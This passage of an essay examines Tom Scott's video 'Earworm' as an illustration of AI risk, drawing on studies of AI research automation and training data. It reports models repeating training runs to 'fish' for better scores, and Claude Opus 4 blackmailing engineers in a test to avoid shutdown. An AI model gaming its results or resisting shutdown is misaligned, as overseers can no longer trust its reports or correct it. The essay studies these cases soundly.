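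Doubling in seven months is fast, but completing 46% of tasks doesn't make research even twice as fast. Suppose agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. Research would take 54% as long, so it would go about 1.85 times as fast. To make it twenty times as fast, agents would have to do 95% of the work. The calculation is crude because people also work faster with AI help and the tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over aren't a random sample, but it shows why the last few per cent matter so much.

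In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether agents could manage a whole research project. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of time on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and no internet access. It asked each model to invent a new method for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch then compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the published method.

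By a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower. When Epoch adjusted for that and excluded gains that shouldn't count, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

Both models then made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The experiment is therefore also evidence of specification gaming, which would hinder an intelligence explosion because an AI can't use illusory improvements to build a better successor.

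The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human method, but the models still didn't match it. Owen and Bye infer that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. However, they tested only one research problem, and they say recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

The measurements could mislead in either direction. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that high scores may exaggerate how close AI is to doing research alone, because most benchmarks cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. On the other hand, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) for METR, reports that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

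Forecasters who have seen this evidence still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They disagreed mainly about the chance of a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving AI research on a fixed stock of computing power. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027.

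Eleven days earlier, Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, had said there was a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Serious forecasters discuss the possibility of an intelligence explosion, including one that runs on the computers a company already has, but the story's speed is harder to support. Erdil described the software-only singularity as something like ten years of progress in six months, or twenty times the normal pace. If Earworm's climb is also worth ten years of progress, it happens at about 3,100 times the normal pace. The story also sets this at Watch Now, a streaming start-up, rather than at one of the companies that spend billions on training AI.

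### What the plot needs and the lesson doesn't

The mites are the easiest part of the story to give up, because Scott needs them only so that software can reach paper and brains. An AI confined to computer networks could still destroy many recordings, but people would remember the songs and could sing them again.

The mites matter to the lesson only because they make the mistake permanent. A misaligned AI would be a nuisance if people could quickly reverse its effects. Any replacement for the mites would have to cause lasting harm before somebody stepped in, but it wouldn't have to be microscopic or enter anyone's brain.

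The same goes for the 28 hours, which explain why Watch Now's engineers never get a second attempt. If Earworm had taken six months, they could have come back from their Christmas break, noticed that it was deleting other people's files and switched it off. OpenAI had that kind of opportunity with GPT-6.1 Astra. But slower progress helps only if somebody is testing the system and is prepared to stop, and Watch Now had no safety protocols. The lesson depends on an AI becoming dangerous before its makers have learned to control it, whether that takes a day or several years.

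The story could work without the misreading. Earworm could understand that "our system" means the company's servers, but have been trained with a reward for every match it removed, wherever the match was. It would delete the same songs, and if you asked whether the engineers wanted this, it might well answer "no". That version would be closer to what METR saw in o3.

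## How the story is used to explain AI risk, and objections to using it

The best-documented use of the video to explain AI risk is Bill Chen's Effective Altruism Forum post of 3 May 2023, *My choice of AI misalignment introduction for a general audience*, which suggests sharing the video with anyone curious about the subject. Chen liked how little the video tries to cover. Most resources for beginners attempt a full overview, while Scott just describes a world. Chen thought the video still touches on very rapid growth in intelligence, the dangers of dealing with a superintelligence, the need for oversight and the difficulty of setting goals.

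The post scored seven points and drew two comments. Ward A called the video good and close to the best choice, but wasn't sure it was the best "for any use case". Peter Slattery promised to watch it, so presumably hadn't seen it in the more than four years since its release.

Very few other uses of the video are on record. No course, reading list or talk is known to rely on it, and AISafety.info's article on fictional misaligned AI covers *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Ex Machina* and *The Terminator* but not Earworm. There is also no reliable dated view count. Scott's friend Simon Willison wrote in *After ten years, it's time to stop making videos* that the channel had over six million subscribers in January 2024, but that doesn't show how many people watched this video. On this evidence, Earworm is one enthusiast's favourite introduction to AI risk but is not a standard text.

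### Later videos, and Scott's own unease

Far more videos about AI risk are now available. Crash Course's *The Alignment Problem Explained* covers misuse by people, alignment and instrumental goals in one episode. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, runs a YouTube channel called AI in Context. ChanaMessinger and Floyd (2026) reported in *New Video* in March that the channel's first video had recently passed 10 million views and its second had passed 3 million.

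The first video dramatises *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. The second, 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, covers the real 16-hour incident in which Elon Musk's chatbot posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The first video drew about three times the audience of the second, but it had also been online longer, and two videos are too few to establish what viewers prefer.

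The channel's third video adapts the scenario from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everybody. Unlike Scott's video, it accompanies the fiction with a direct statement of the argument, current research and interviews with people who disagree, including a member of Congress and a former White House adviser on AI. It also directs viewers to a page about what to do next.

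Those additions can make the video harder to follow. One commenter, Jacob Peacock, liked it but thought it might be too technical for a general audience. Another, Simon Newstead, couldn't tell how the AI had stopped its competitors or why it acted as it did at the end. Earworm's motives are easier to follow because nearly everything it does serves its goal of deleting songs. Scott's six-minute video is probably the better introduction, and the longer videos are probably better for someone who then asks whether any of it is likely.

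Scott has also talked about AI outside his fiction. Birchtree's *Tom Scott on AI in February 2023* (2026) quotes a video he made about two months after ChatGPT came out. He said he had complained for years that little had changed since smartphones, and "maybe I should have been careful what I wished for". A small coding project with ChatGPT had convinced him that the technology was already disruptive.

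Scott was uneasy about a tool that worked well and might upset a world he had become comfortable in, whereas the worry in "Earworm" is about a machine that misreads its instructions. His remarks are therefore poor evidence that he regards his 2018 story as a warning. He also asks publicists on his website not to contact him about AI products, but this is poor evidence too, since he turns away anything to do with computers or video games as well.

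### Stories as evidence

AISafety.info tells its readers to treat fictional AIs as "illustrations rather than arguments". It adds that some dangerous scenarios are rarely told because they would make dull films. People who learn about AI risk from stories will therefore hear mostly about the kinds of failure that suit a plot.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written for the AI company Mechanize, makes a stronger objection to the whole field. It says that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer and no single text that unites it. The title calls the case for AI risk "stories", which puts it in the same category as Scott's video.

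The objection is correct about the video. It contains no observations, and its details make the story more vivid but less likely. The plot includes the misreading, the overnight rise in intelligence, the mites, their spread into brains and the failure of every attempt to stop them. If each of these five steps had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be one in 32, or about 3%, and even odds are too high for the mites.

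The general claim that a capable AI might pursue something its makers didn't intend could come true in many ways besides the one in Earworm. Support for the claim has to come from arguments such as Omohundro's and tests such as METR's, which critics can dispute without mentioning Earworm. The story is useful for explaining what the claim means, but viewers learn the wrong thing if they finish the video more frightened and with no better idea of what would count for or against the claim.

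Scott's format makes that mistake a little easier, because he presents the fiction in the style of his factual videos. But the story avoids a common problem with *The Terminator*, since viewers are unlikely to think Earworm is malicious. AISafety.info notes that many people in the field dislike the *Terminator* comparison because audiences see Skynet, the film's AI, as malicious when it should be merely indifferent.

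### Companies and copyright

Some people object that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from what companies and laws are doing now. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* called such narratives important but worried they could distract from pressing issues. One interviewee said that vivid thought experiments make the subject very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

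This objection fits "Earworm" poorly, because a negligent start-up and the copyright rules it has to follow cause all the trouble. The story can be read as a satire on a company that treats a legal duty as a technical chore, and on a legal system that treats every copy of a song as a potential offence. In that reading, launching the system unsupervised is a worse mistake than the wording of its instruction, and the remedy is a regulator or a competent manager. But the superintelligence soon takes over the plot, so a viewer could easily forget that the company launched it.

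The copyright half of the satire still applies. Techdirt's *YouTuber Copyright Struck After Others Layer AI Voiceovers On Video Game Music* describes two claims against Nubzombie, who had posted a playthrough of the game *Silent Hill 2*. Other people had set up automatic copyright enforcement for their own versions of "Promise", which Akira Yamaoka wrote for the game. At least one of them had only added an AI-generated voice to the piece. A few days earlier, YouTube had briefly taken down a video in which the chip company NVIDIA demonstrated its own technology. An Italian news channel had used the footage in a report and copyrighted the report, so the automated system treated NVIDIA's original as the copy.

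In both cases the software seems to have matched the material correctly, but the record of who owned it was wrong. Earworm also relies on a record, the EU's master database, and the story doesn't address whether the entries are right. If somebody had falsely registered a folk song, Earworm would have erased it too, and nobody would have remembered the song well enough to dispute the registration.

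Researchers can test whether stories of catastrophe make people care less about harms like these. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

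The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe in every group, both for AI's capability to cause harm and for the likelihood of it. One sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was just short of significance after correction for the number of tests, and there was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

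This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that fear of one thing displaces fear of another. It is weaker evidence about a six-minute story, which might affect people more than five headlines do. The study also measured individuals' opinions, whereas critics may be thinking of newspapers and parliaments, where time spent on one subject can't be spent on another.

A related worry is that such stories don't move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more than those about extinction. "Earworm" falls somewhere between the two. Its AI is extremely powerful, but nearly everyone survives, and viewers can easily picture the loss.

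### Stories as training data

The last objection, which would have made little sense in 2018, is that language models learn from text on the internet, including a great many stories about AI systems that turn on people. In March 2025, Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that a model trained to predict text about AIs with bad goals may become more likely to adopt bad goals itself. The mechanism could be role-play. A company tells the model that it is an AI, and the model continues the way its training text suggests an AI would.

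Turner wanted researchers to measure the effect first, compare remedies on small models, and then try the best ones at scale. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes three possible remedies: removing such text from the training data, labelling it so the model learns to treat it as a bad example, or adding many stories about AIs that behave well. Turner told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", though the mechanism was probably real.

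The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with the post but asked Turner to make clear that people had not been wrong to write about misaligned AI, since they must be able to discuss openly how it could happen. Turner added the disclaimer "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations", which *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* reproduces along with the discussion. He also doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of other words and word fragments.

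Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) then ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four language models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. The first model got ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two got the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Some of the invented documents were science fiction passages and film plots.

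Each model then answered thousands of questions as an AI assistant, choosing between an acceptable action and a misaligned one that offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered the situations in only some of the questions.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned answers, situations covered | Misaligned answers, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
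| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI seems to matter, since the model trained on the least of it did better than the one trained on ordinary text. But the filter removed news and research along with fiction, so the improvement can't be attributed specifically to removing stories about evil robots. The documents about good AIs had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while those about bad AIs had a small effect, and only on the situations they described. Many of the documents about good AIs show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, so a story can be useful for training even if its AI is tempted to do harm.

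Tice and colleagues then trained all four models in the same way to behave as assistants. The model trained on text about bad AIs ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. But adding examples of bad AIs near the end of the initial training could cause a lasting increase in misalignment. The models were also small and far less capable than the best available, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

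The AI company Anthropic has since applied the idea to one of its own failures. In a fictional test scenario, its model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down in up to 96% of runs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) concluded that the model's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, and that in this very different setting Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. It then fell back on earlier expectations of how an AI would act, which the paper says it had "most likely" learned from science fiction. This account fits the results of a similar test, in which Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the same family, misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

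Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, reports that the company cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles the company wants Claude to follow. Anthropic was more definite about the cause on social media, where it blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, presented this to a general audience as a finding about fiction.

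*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical post from the same month, points out that the research doesn't establish this. ("Hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about.) Claude might have learned blackmail from stories about people, such as an employee afraid of being fired, and many good examples could suppress the behaviour wherever it came from. A commenter replied that the success of the positive stories at least makes Anthropic's explanation plausible. That seems right, but the critic's main objection still holds because Anthropic never compared a Claude that had read about evil AIs with one that hadn't.

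*Story Imprinting* (2026) makes the critic's alternative more credible. Researchers trained models on 6,000 stories about human characters, and the AI assistant took on the characters' traits and preferences, especially those of characters who resembled it. Even if a company removed every rogue AI from its training data, its models would still be learning from human characters who scheme.

One more video can hardly matter on this scale. Six minutes of narration is perhaps 1,000 words, and Tice and colleagues added the equivalent of about four million such scripts to get their six-point rise. Even if the effect turns out to be much larger in bigger models, avoiding the subject of misaligned AI would be a poor remedy. As Martin Randall argued under Turner's post, developers can learn that they need to filter their data only if somebody talks about the problem, and it is too late to withdraw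 stories such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*.
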